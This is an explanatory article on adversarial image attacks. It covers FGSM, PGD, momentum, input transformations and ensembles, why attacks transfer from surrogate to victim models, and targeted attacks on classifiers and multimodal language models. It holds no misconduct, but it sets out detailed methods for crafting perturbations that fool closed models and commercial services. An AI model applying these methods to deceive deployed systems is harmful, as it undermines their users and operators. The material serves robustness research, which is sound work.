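# Single-step, iterative and intermediate-target adversarial attacks on image models

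## What do single-step, iterative and intermediate-target attacks do?

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misread it. To a person, the altered image looks the same or, at worst, a little grainy. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by roughly the smallest amount that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, then labelled the picture a gibbon.

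Methods for finding such alterations use anywhere from one calculation to several hundred in a row. Some newer methods also revise a text description of the image, or the attack's goal, as they run. Researchers use all of these methods to measure how robust a model is, but a weak attack can make a fragile model seem robust.

### The budget, the surrogate and the victim

A digital colour picture holds three numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. The *perturbation budget*, written ε (epsilon), is the most that any of these numbers may change. With a budget of 8/255, a value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Some papers rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1, which makes the same budget about 0.03. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) tested budgets from 2/255, which it describes as near-imperceptible, to 32/255, which it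 calls clearly visible. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives 16/255 as common practice for image classifiers. The budget doesn't limit how many numbers may change, so an attack may alter all 150,528 numbers in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

To decide whether to raise or lower each pixel value, the attacker needs a gradient, which lists how fast the model's error would rise if each value went up a little. Anyone who has the model's weights can compute it. An attacker who doesn't have them can compute the perturbation on a different model, the *surrogate*, and then try the finished image on the closed model, the *victim*. *Transferability* is how often this works. It works because models with different architectures, trained on different subsets of the data, often misclassify the same altered image, a pattern that Goodfellow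 and colleagues set out to explain. But some of what makes an attack stronger on the surrogate doesn't help it fool the victim, or even makes it less effective there. Researchers then say that the attack has *overfitted* the surrogate.

An attacker can also target a closed model by sending it many test images and estimating a gradient from its outputs. *Chain of Attack* (Xie, Bie and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these query-based methods from transfer attacks because they extract information from the victim model and because the repeated queries take a long time.

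Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, while a *targeted* attack has to produce one particular wrong output. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives a practical reason to use targeted attacks, even though they are harder. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, has a thousand classes, so an untargeted attack can succeed merely by making the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another.

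No method is guaranteed to make a model misread an image. Kurakin and colleagues acknowledge this, and they call every image their methods produce "adversarial" whether or not it fools the classifier. The *attack success rate* is the share of these images that do fool the model. For untargeted attacks on classifiers, Wang and colleagues count the images that the victim model labels wrongly. For models that answer in sentences, papers use different standards for how close an answer must be to count as a match.

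### One gradient, one move

Goodfellow and colleagues called their method the *fast gradient sign method*, or FGSM. Write x for the original image, y for its correct label and J for the loss, the number that grows as the model gets the label more wrong. Training lowers J by adjusting the weights. FGSM leaves the weights alone, computes the gradient of J with respect to the pixels once, and sets

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

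Here ∇ₓ J is the gradient. The sign function discards its size and keeps its direction, giving +1 where a higher pixel value would raise the loss and −1 where a lower one would. Every value with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by the full budget, however small its effect on the loss. This is reasonable because the budget applies to each value separately, so changing one pixel less would not allow a larger change to another.

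A linear model is the easiest place to see why such tiny changes add up. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight and sums the results. Suppose the picture has n values and the weights have average size m. Moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of values even when the budget ε stays fixed. For a picture with 150,528 values and a budget of 8/255, the increase is about 4,700 times m. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out. If all the weights have the same size, adding or subtracting ε at random typically shifts the sum by only about 12 times m, so the deliberate pattern has nearly 400 times the effect.

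Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen in them. Their simplest test used logistic regression, a linear model for which FGSM gives the exact worst case. The model misclassified 1.6% of the original images of handwritten 3s and 7s, and 99% of FGSM images with a budget of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale.

A targeted version needs only a change of sign, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) shows by printing the two formulas together. With t for the label that the attacker wants, the rule becomes

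x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, t))

The loss now measures how far the model is from giving the wanted wrong answer, so the attacker goes downhill instead of uphill.

### Many small moves

A gradient is a local measurement. By the time every pixel has moved by the whole budget, the direction that raised the loss at the start may no longer raise it. Kurakin and colleagues dealt with this by taking a small step, measuring again and stepping again. Their *basic iterative method* starts from the original image, x₀ = x, and repeats

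xₖ₊₁ = Clip{ xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₖ, y)) }

The step size is α, and each step uses the gradient at the current image xₖ. Clip changes any pixel value that is more than ε from its value in the original image, or outside the range from 0 to 255, to the nearest allowed value.

Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of 1, a single level on the 0-to-255 scale, and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for a budget of 8 and 20 for a budget of 16. This rule of thumb allowed enough steps to reach the edge of the budget while keeping the computation manageable. For their targeted version, they subtracted the step, as above, and targeted the class to which the model gave the lowest probability, which for an image of a dog might be "aeroplane".

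Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the same loop as a standard tool of optimisation, *projected gradient descent* or PGD. They asked for the permitted change that gives the highest loss, and searched for it with

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₖ, y)) )

The projection Π returns any point outside the permitted set to the nearest point inside it. When the budget limits the change to each pixel value separately, projecting a point means clipping each value, so Π and Clip are equivalent. PGD raises the loss, but it is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. The main practical difference is that PGD starts at a random point within the budget instead of at the original image.

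Suppose a pixel value is 100, the budget is 8 and each step is 2. If the random start puts the value at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing up, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection pulls back to 108. It stays there until the gradient changes sign. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of this size when they trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Seven steps of 2 could move a value 14 levels, so the projection is needed to keep values within the budget. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, describe the basic iterative method with a step size equal to the budget divided by the number of steps. The steps then add up to exactly the budget, so only values near 0 or 255 ever need correcting.

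These iterative attacks use the sign of the gradient partly for convenience. Mądry and colleagues kept it because it makes the step size simpler to choose. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (Hou, Gao and Liu, 2025) gives a general recipe for iterative attacks in which each step follows the gradient itself.

Because PGD starts from a random point, researchers can rerun it to check whether it got stuck at a weak adversarial example. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that attacks using only gradients will not find much better adversarial examples than PGD. This remains a conjecture, and they allow that isolated points with higher loss may exist that gradient-based attacks would not find.

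Extra steps can strengthen an attack on the model that supplies the gradients, but a single step can cause most of the drop in accuracy. In "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks", one CIFAR-10 network trained to resist PGD classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. When attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255, FGSM reduced accuracy to 56.1%, seven steps of PGD to 50.0% and twenty steps to 45.8%. When the allowed change is small, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD.

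People occasionally use the name PGD for a single-step attack. Mądry and colleagues described FGSM as a "one-step scheme" and PGD as its multi-step variant, and Curl and colleagues still sort the methods that way. PGD has the same formula as FGSM if it takes only one step, starts at the original image and uses a step as large as the budget. With a random start, the result differs a little, because the gradient comes from a displaced image and a pixel value that was displaced against the direction of the step may not reach the limit. In what follows, "single-step attack" means FGSM or PGD cut to one step, and "PGD" alone means the multi-step attack.

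### Images and texts in one space

All of these formulas require a loss, which so far has depended on a fixed list of labels. A vision-language model, which takes an image and answers in words, has no such list, so attacks on these models often use a similarity measure from CLIP. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet.

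CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each network turns its input into a vector, called an *embedding*. Both produce vectors of the same length, so CLIP can compare a picture directly with a sentence. In training, CLIP compares every image with every text in a batch of N matching pairs. Training then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N false ones. As a result, the embeddings of a picture of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" end up close together. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which makes more than a billion comparisons per batch.

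Closeness here means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. CLIP first scales every embedding to length 1, so the denominator is 1 and the similarity equals the dot product u · v.

Let E be the surrogate's image encoder and e the embedding of the target, which may be a sentence or a picture of what the sentence describes. The attacker runs PGD with the cosine similarity cos(E(x′), e) in place of the loss, and adds each step because the goal is to increase the similarity. The budget and projection are unchanged.

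The attacker's real goal, as Xie and colleagues formulate it, is to make the victim's answer resemble the target text. The attacker has no gradient for that, so the attack has to use the surrogate's cosine similarity instead. An attack can raise this similarity a great deal and hardly bring the victim's answer any closer to the target text.

Researchers often use CLIP again to evaluate the results. In this literature, the *CLIP score* uses CLIP's text encoders to compare the victim model's answer with the target text. When Xie and colleagues showed five victim models unaltered images and drew the target captions at random, the average scores were already between about 40 and 48 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. A score of 45 after an attack may therefore mean that the attack had no effect.

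### Three separate choices

An attacker can independently choose how many gradient steps to take, whether to feed a new description of the altered image back into the objective, and whether to change the target during the attack. Descriptions of newer attacks tend to conflate these choices.

Every iterative attack recomputes the gradient at the current image. Some also use another model to describe the altered image, and that description becomes part of what the attack optimises. Chain of Attack, by Xie and colleagues, does this with a new caption at every step while the target stays fixed. Attacks with changing targets aim at a temporary goal first. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) introduces PRAF-Attack, an attack on multimodal large language models (MLLMs) that builds a separate target for each stage by processing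 images at progressive resolutions.

| Attack | Gradient steps | Fresh description in the objective | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One | None | Fixed, if there is one |
| PGD | Many | None | Fixed, if there is one |
| Chain of Attack | Many | New caption at every step | Fixed |
| PRAF-Attack | Many | No caption, but a new selection of image patches at every step | Changes by stage |

The last row shows that the categories overlap somewhat. PRAF-Attack compares patches of the current image with the target and keeps only the best-matching ones in its objective, which is a form of non-verbal feedback.

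The word "intermediate" can also describe things other than targets. The intermediate captions in Chain of Attack record how a captioning model describes the image at successive points in the attack, and they are not chosen as goals. In a run illustrated by Xie and colleagues, the captions begin with a bird in a park and end with two boys playing baseball. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019), Huang, Katsman and colleagues use the word for a layer inside the surrogate. Their Intermediate Level Attack first runs an ordinary attack, notes how the result disturbs one inner layer, and then looks for an image that disturbs the layer further in the same direction. The objective changes between the two stages, but neither stage needs a target label.

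A fair comparison changes one of these choices at a time. Chain of Attack differs from FGSM in taking more steps, using captions and usually computing its loss on embeddings instead of labels, so a difference in success could come from any of the three. To isolate the effect of the new captions, one would run the same loop with and without them, keeping the surrogate, budget, target and number of steps the same. Huang and colleagues kept the total number of iterations equal when they tested their two-stage method. They compared ten iterations of the ordinary attack plus ten of refinement with twenty iterations of the ordinary attack.

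However, attacks with the same number of steps can require different amounts of computation. Curl and colleagues ran all their iterative attacks for ten steps, but one of them, VMI-FGSM, also samples 20 neighbouring images at every step to steady its gradient, adding about 200 gradients per image. Wang and colleagues ask authors to report such overheads. They also recommend saving each altered image as an ordinary image file before testing it on the victim model, because several studies have tested images with fractional pixel values, which such files cannot store.

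## Do extra gradient steps make an attack fit its surrogate too closely?

Many small steps fool the surrogate more often than one large step does. But two groups of researchers found in 2016 and 2017 that images made with the basic iterative method were often less likely than FGSM images to fool victim models, and both groups suspected overfitting. Later experiments complicate that explanation, because the attacks differed in both how far they moved the pixel values and how many gradients they used.

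Both groups ran untargeted attacks. Many papers call the basic iterative method I-FGSM. "Plain iteration" here means that method with nothing added.

### The early experiments

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, attacked four closely related ImageNet classifiers: two copies of Inception v3 trained from different random initial weights, an Inception v3 with a different activation function, and Inception v4. They altered 1,000 images on each model, with a budget of 16/255, and tested them on the other three. The transfer rate was the share of successful attacks on the surrogate that the victim also misclassified, where success meant that the surrogate classified the image correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. Averaged over the twelve pairs of surrogate and victim, the rate was 54% for FGSM and 39% for plain iteration. An iterative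 attack aimed at the least likely class fooled its surrogate more than 99% of the time, but only 12% of those successes transferred.

This way of counting favours FGSM. FGSM fools its surrogate less often, so the images that pass the filter are presumably easier to attack, and a victim is also more likely to get them wrong. When Kurakin and colleagues counted every image, FGSM averaged 51% and plain iteration 46%, so FGSM's lead shrank from 15 points to about 5. Those figures also include photographs that the victim would have misclassified without any attack, and Inception v3 gets about a fifth of ImageNet wrong. FGSM kept a clearer lead, 26% to 17%, when an attack counted as a success only if the correct label dropped out of the victim's top five predictions.

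Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative methods might overfit the parameters of a specific network, but they offered this as one possible explanation and hadn't studied it further. They still concluded that single-step attacks were the best choice against closed models.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, made the same comparison with a wider mix of architectures: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-152. They used 1,000 images that all the models classified correctly, so existing errors didn't count as successful attacks. With a budget of 16/255, ten steps of plain iteration fooled the surrogate at least 98.6% of the time, while FGSM did so 55% to 73% of the time. FGSM still transferred better in ten of the twelve surrogate-victim pairs. From Inception v3 to ResNet-152, for example, it succeeded on 25.3% of images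 and plain iteration on 16.2%. Iteration transferred better in the other two pairs, by 3 and 5 percentage points, and Inception v3 was the victim in both.

Dong and colleagues then varied the number of steps from one to ten, using Inception v3 as the surrogate. The success rate on the surrogate rose from 72% with one step, which is FGSM, to 100% with ten, but it gradually fell on the three victim models. They took these results as proof that iterative attacks easily overfit the surrogate.

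### An example with two pixel values

Two numbers are enough to show how this could happen. Let d₁ and d₂ be the changes to two pixel values, each of which may move by at most 1. Suppose the losses are

surrogate: d₁ + 0.2 d₂ − 0.5 d₂²

victim: d₁ + 0.3 d₂

At the start, the surrogate's slope is 1 in d₁ and 0.2 in d₂. Both slopes are positive, so FGSM raises d₁ and d₂ to their limit of 1. The surrogate's loss at (1, 1) is 1 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, and the victim's is 1.3.

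An iterative attack might take four sign steps of 0.25 instead. The surrogate's slope in d₂ is 0.2 − d₂, which turns negative once d₂ passes 0.2, so the attack keeps reversing direction in d₂.

| Step | Slope in d₂ before the step | New position (d₁, d₂) | Surrogate loss | Victim loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 2 | −0.05 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.77 | 0.83 |
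| 4 | −0.05 | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The iterative attack reaches a loss of 1.0 on both models. This is higher than FGSM's loss on the surrogate, where the highest possible loss is 1.02, but lower than FGSM's loss on the victim. The extra gradients accurately reflected a bend in the surrogate's loss that the victim's loss doesn't have.

This example illustrates a possibility but proves nothing about real networks, because the result depends entirely on the losses chosen. If the victim's loss were d₁ − 0.3 d₂, the iterative attack would do better on the victim too, reaching a loss of 1.0 compared with 0.7 for the single-step attack.

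### Too many steps or too little movement?

FGSM's perturbation is also longer in this example, with length √2 (about 1.41) compared with 1 for the iterative attack. The same happens with real images, where FGSM uses the full budget on nearly every pixel value, so hardly any permitted perturbation can be longer. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) warns that one attack may transfer better than another simply because it changes the image more.

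Dong and colleagues set the step size in a way that makes this problem worse. They divide the budget by the number of steps, so with a budget of 16, each of ten steps is 1.6. A pixel value then changes by the full 16 only if its gradient has the same sign all ten times. If one step goes the other way, the value changes by 12.8, and if three do, it changes by 6.4. With more steps, the gradient has more chances to change sign, so the perturbation tends to shrink.

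In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) kept the step size fixed and increased the number of steps. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the usual budget of 16/255, plain iteration transferred better as they added steps, overtook FGSM, and then levelled off. They concluded that the earlier attacks had taken too few steps. Transfer closely followed the perturbation's length, but they point out that length can't be the only cause, or iteration would never have overtaken FGSM.

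The two findings are compatible because Dong and colleagues split a fixed distance into an increasing number of steps, while Zhang and colleagues allowed the steps to add up to more than the budget, so a pixel value that reversed early could still reach the limit later. The two-pixel example can't reproduce this recovery. Further steps of 0.25 only move d₂ back and forth between 0 and 0.25, and the victim's loss never rises above 1.08. If real attacks do recover with more steps, the harmful kind of curvature in the example can't be the only thing affecting them.

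Studies of newer attacks mostly find that more steps help. In *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024), success rose with the number of steps for most attacks tested, and the gains slowed or stopped at around 20 to 30 steps. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) compared runs of 10 to 400 steps and found that success generally increased with more steps for both untargeted and targeted attacks.

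The one clear exception is in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021), which tested an attack that combined momentum with two kinds of image transformation. Going from 10 steps to 50 raised its success on undefended models by an average of 6.9%. On models with defences, success rose and then fell as steps were added. That is what one would expect if the attack eventually fits the surrogate too closely to work as well on the victim, and it suggests that the best number of steps depends on the victim.

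### What the attack might be fitting

In the two-pixel example, the overfitting comes from curvature that is peculiar to the surrogate. If the same is true of real models, removing some of that curvature from the gradient should improve transfer. *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2020) roughly tests this prediction. It runs the surrogate as usual but treats part of the network as linear when it computes the gradient. The resulting gradient describes the surrogate less accurately, yet the attack transfers better. This fits the curvature explanation, but treating the network as linear also lets through gradient signals that its activation functions would have blocked, which could improve transfer for a different reason.

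Different models share some of the curvature in their loss surfaces. When Dong and colleagues raised the perturbation budget as far as 40/255, FGSM became less effective even on its own surrogate, because the loss no longer changed linearly, as FGSM assumes it does. If the surrogate's loss curves in a similar way to the victim's, an attack that follows the curve should work better on both. So curvature alone is not a reason to expect iterative attacks to transfer worse.

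A second explanation concerns the shape of the place where the attack ends up. A *sharp maximum* is a narrow peak in the loss, and a *flat maximum* is a broad one. The victim's loss surface resembles the surrogate's but doesn't match it exactly. A small mismatch can put an image that sits on a narrow peak at the bottom of a slope, while an image on a broad peak would still have a high loss. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* turns this idea into an attack called RAP. At each step, RAP first looks for the nearby change n that lowers the surrogate's loss most, and then updates the image to raise the loss at that worst nearby point:

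maximise over x′ the minimum over n of J(x′ + n, y)

The evidence for this explanation comes largely from attacks that search for flat maxima and transfer well. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes several, all computed on ResNet-50 and tested on twelve other models. Momentum alone has an average success rate of 33% on those twelve. The average is 39% for an attack that penalises large gradients (GNP), 50% for RAP, 68% for a later gradient-penalty method (PGN) and 76% for one that searches for flat neighbourhoods (MEF). Searching for flatness therefore seems to help, but the gain varies widely between attacks.

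These attacks also tend to combine gradients from several nearby images, which makes it hard to say what causes the improvement. The GRA attack, which corrects its gradient using the average over neighbouring images, reaches 65% without an explicit flatness term. Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, say that this kind of averaging also flattens the loss surface. If so, GRA supports the flatness explanation, but averaging could equally help by removing noise from the gradient, with flatness as a side effect.

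Niu and colleagues also argue that averaging over random neighbours can lead the attack to a peak that is broad but too low, so the image doesn't fool models reliably. They instead sample each new neighbour along the direction of the previous gradient, which they say leads to peaks that are both broad and high. They illustrate this with their own plots of the loss surface, so the evidence isn't independent.

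Sharpness and surrogate-specific curvature are different problems. In the two-pixel example, the surrogate's loss curves by the same amount everywhere, so there is no flatter region along d₂. Averaging the slope over neighbours on both sides gives the slope in the middle, so the attack would take the same four steps.

A third explanation concerns how changes to different pixels combine. Suppose altering one pixel raises the loss by 1, altering another also raises it by 1, and altering both raises it by 3. The extra 1 is an *interaction*. If altering both raised the loss by only 1.5, the interaction would be −0.5. An attack that depends on positive interactions is fragile, because if the victim model responds differently to one of the pixels, the attack may lose the joint effect as well.

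Xin Wang, Jie Ren and others proposed this account in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*. According to the review by Wang and colleagues, negative interactions within a perturbation are associated with better transfer, and the resulting attack adds a penalty to the loss to limit interactions. This would explain why iteration can hurt transfer, since each new gradient depends on the changes already made. An iterative attack can therefore build up combinations of changes, while FGSM chooses every change separately. But overfitting can also occur without interactions. In the two-pixel example, the surrogate's loss is the sum of one term in d₁ and another in d₂, so there are no interactions, yet the iterative attack still does worse on the victim.

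Zhang and colleagues point to the loss function instead. If a three-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.64 and the other two 0.29 and 0.07, the usual loss, cross-entropy, pushes up the score of the likelier wrong class about four times as hard as that of the other. This fools the surrogate quickly, but it relies on the surrogate's runner-up, which may differ in another model. Zhang and colleagues changed the loss so that it pushes up the scores of all wrong classes equally.

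They judged the result by where the correct class ranked among the victim's 1,000 guesses. With the usual loss, 20 steps of 1/255 moved the correct class down to about 15th place on average, and larger steps moved it to about 40th. They report that the new loss moves it down further on both the surrogate and the victims. They also argue that an attack which defeats the surrogate by a wide margin can transfer better, so strength on the surrogate isn't harmful in itself.

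### Momentum

Dong and colleagues proposed a simple remedy for plain iteration, which is to remember earlier gradients. Their method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total g and steps in the direction of its sign:

gₖ₊₁ = μ gₖ + ∇ₓ J(xₖ, y) / ‖∇ₓ J(xₖ, y)‖₁

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + α · sign(gₖ₊₁)

The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dividing by it stops one step with unusually large gradients from dominating the total. μ sets how much of the previous total each step keeps. With μ = 0 the method is the plain iterative attack, and with μ = 1 it adds up all the gradients so far. The attack transferred best at around μ = 1.

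Adding momentum raised average success on the ordinary victims from 24% for plain iteration to 52%, compared with 29% for FGSM. On the surrogate, momentum still succeeded at least 98.5% of the time. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of steps from one to ten, momentum's success on the victims stayed high instead of falling.

They attributed this to successive updates pointing in more similar directions with momentum than without it, which may carry the image past small peaks that exist only in the surrogate. They also noted that steadier updates make the perturbation longer, which may help by itself. Length can't explain the whole gain, though, because FGSM's perturbation is about as long as the budget allows, and the momentum attack transferred nearly twice as well.

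Momentum does not prevent every case of overfitting either. In the two-pixel example with μ = 1, the first slope in d₂ outweighs the weak opposite slope at the second step, so d₂ goes to 0.25 and then 0.5. The surrogate's curvature then reverses the update, and d₂ returns to 0.25 and then 0. After four steps the attack is at (1, 0), where plain iteration also ended.

### Random transformations

Another remedy is to compute each gradient on a modified copy of the image. At each step, the *diverse inputs method* (DIM) resizes the image and pads it back to a fixed size, choosing the new size and position at random, before passing it to the surrogate. A pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with the surrogate's filters will lose its effect on many of these copies, so its contributions tend to cancel out over the run. Patterns that keep their effect are more likely to depend on features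 that other models also use.

Other methods vary the image in different ways. The scale-invariant method averages gradients over several scaled copies of the image, and Admix blends in a small amount of an image from another class. The translation-invariant method, TIM, is designed to produce a perturbation that still works when the image shifts. Computing a gradient for every shifted copy would be slow, so TIM blurs a single gradient to get a similar result.

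In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, adding DIM to momentum raises average success on the twelve victims from 33% to 46%. Adding TIM instead raises the average only to 34%, but it changes which models the attack fools. Success rises from 13% to 32% against DiffPure, a defence that uses a diffusion model to clean the image before classification, but falls from 28% to 19% against Swin, a vision transformer. An evaluation with a narrow set of victims could therefore make TIM look very good or useless.

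Attacks usually fool their surrogate more often than other models, but some transformations reverse this gap. DeCoWA, an attack that warps the image elastically before each gradient computation, fools its surrogate, ResNet-50, on 92.6% of images, but it fools VGG-16 on 98.7%, MobileNet-v2 on 97.7% and Inception v3 on 94.2%. The models may have misclassified some of these images even before the attack.

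### Several surrogates

Dong and colleagues compared making an adversarial example to training a model, with the surrogates as the training data and the victim as the test data. An attack with one surrogate is like a model trained on a single example, so we should expect it to generalise badly. With more surrogates, a perturbation has to work on several models at once, so the peculiarities of any one model matter less.

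In the two-pixel example, a second surrogate could have the loss d₁ + 0.2 d₂ + 0.5 d₂², which bends the opposite way from the first. The bends cancel when the two losses are averaged, leaving d₁ + 0.2 d₂. Every gradient step then raises both d₁ and d₂, and the iterative attack reaches (1, 1), where the victim's loss is 1.3. Real models' peculiarities won't cancel so neatly, and they won't cancel at all if every surrogate has the same ones.

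Dong and colleagues tested this by using three of their four ordinary classifiers as surrogates and holding out the fourth as the victim. They averaged the models' logits, the raw scores that a classifier turns into probabilities, which worked better than averaging the probabilities or the losses. Over the four choices of victim, FGSM succeeded on 40% of images on average, plain iteration on 58% and iteration with momentum on 79%. The same ten-step plain iteration that trailed FGSM by about 4 points with one surrogate beat it by 18 with three.

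The reversal wasn't universal. In another experiment, Dong and colleagues limited the overall length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel value. Plain iteration then transferred slightly worse than a single step to ResNet-152, and also worse to three victim models trained on adversarial examples from several models. Iteration with momentum transferred much better than a single step in all of these cases.

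Momentum and ensembles work well together. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the combination won both the untargeted and targeted attack tracks of a contest at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. The untargeted entry by Dong and colleagues used an ensemble of eight models.

An attacker with few models can also vary the surrogate during the attack. In *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) still describe ordinary attacks as overfitting to artefacts of the surrogate. Their method temporarily adjusts the surrogate's weights to make it harder to fool, and uses the results to learn a better starting perturbation. They report a 26.2% gain in success across ten victim models. Their classification experiments used Inception v3 as a second model to guide the starting point, so some of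 the gain may come from that extra model.

### The recent benchmarks

The old ranking still holds under the old settings. The figures below come from the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps for the iterative attacks. The victims are seven ordinary models and five defences. The published averages include the surrogate, which hides much of the difference in transfer, so the averages here exclude it.

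| Attack | Success on the surrogate | Average success on twelve victims |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 28.7% |
| Plain iteration | 99.6% | 21.7% |
| Momentum | 99.9% | 33.1% |
| Momentum with DIM | 98.7% | 45.6% |
| DeCoWA | 92.6% | 72.9% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 75.7% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 90.4% |

FGSM beats plain iteration on all twelve victims, although on some defences the difference is less than one point. Momentum beats FGSM on every victim except DiffPure. The strongest attack in the table, OPS, combines image transformations with random perturbations and succeeds about four times as often as plain iteration on models other than its surrogate. All of these iterative attacks take ten steps, so the number of steps doesn't explain the differences between them, though many of the stronger ones compute several gradients per step.

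The rule that one step transfers better therefore applies to plain iteration with a single surrogate, and even then it depends on the step size. The benchmark's ten steps add up to exactly the budget, and Zhang and colleagues blamed this arrangement for plain iteration's poor transfer. The benchmark results don't show whether plain iteration would still transfer worse than FGSM after 50 or 100 steps of the same size.

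A second 2026 comparison, the study of medical images by Curl and colleagues, is weak evidence against the ranking. On victim models, FGSM and five iterative attacks all succeeded between 80.5% and 81.4% of the time, and an ensemble attack reached 92.3%. But the classifiers had trained on ordinary photographs and the researchers didn't adapt them to the medical data, so they would make many mistakes with no attack at all. For the vision transformers, the correlation between success and perturbation size was only 0.01, which is hard to explain if the attacks caused most of the errors.

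The ensemble result of 92.3% also may not measure transfer to an unseen model. Curl and colleagues describe the attack as combining gradients from all the surrogates in a family of architectures, and they tested it on models from the same family. If the ensemble included the victim, the attack used the victim's own gradients.

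## Why do targeted attacks need many steps?

A targeted attack, which seeks one particular wrong answer, usually needs many more steps to transfer well than an attack that only has to cause some error, which can do so after ten. Early researchers often stopped targeted attacks so soon that they underestimated how well these attacks could transfer.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, compared untargeted and targeted attacks on five ImageNet classifiers: three ResNets, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. They used 100 images that all five models classified correctly and gave each a target label far in meaning from the correct one. With a single surrogate, one of their untargeted methods fooled the other models on 61% to 95% of images, but targeted images almost never made another model give the target label. Many more did when they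 computed each image on several surrogates together. Some targeted images also worked on Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service.

A targeted attack can remove the correct label without producing the target label. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) computed targeted images on four classifiers and tested 100 of them on Google Cloud Vision, which returns up to ten labels per image. With their best attack, the correct label was missing from 51 of the responses, but the target label appeared in only 18.

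### Leaving one class and reaching another

Suppose two classifiers give a photograph of a dog the same scores: 10 for the correct breed, 8 for a similar breed and 2 for the target class, "aeroplane". On the surrogate, the attack lowers the correct breed's score by 6 and raises the aeroplane score by 8. Only half of each change carries over to the victim.

| | Correct breed | Similar breed | Aeroplane |
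|---|---|---|---|
| Both models before the attack | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Surrogate after the attack | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Victim after the attack | 7 | 8 | 6 |

The surrogate now classifies the image as "aeroplane", while the victim classifies it as the similar breed, so the attack succeeds as an untargeted attack but fails as a targeted one. The victim's label becomes wrong once more than a third of the change carries over, but it becomes "aeroplane" only if more than three quarters does.

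The attacker can compensate by taking more steps after the surrogate predicts the target label. If these steps raise the surrogate's aeroplane score from 10 to 16, the total rise is 14. Half of that rise brings the victim's aeroplane score to 9, which is enough for the victim to predict aeroplane.

Real attacks also get harder as the target's starting score falls. With the usual cross-entropy loss, Zhao and colleagues reached the target 89.9% of the time when it was the classifier's second choice for the original image, but only 25.1% when it ranked last among the 1,000 classes.

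They also suggest that targeted and untargeted attacks depend on different features. When they started from random noise and let the attack change the image without limit, the results partly resembled the target class. They concluded that targeted transfer relies on features that many models learn and people can recognise, whereas an untargeted attack can exploit patterns that mean nothing to a person. If so, a targeted attack has to build up something like a faint picture of the target, and a single gradient is unlikely to supply one.

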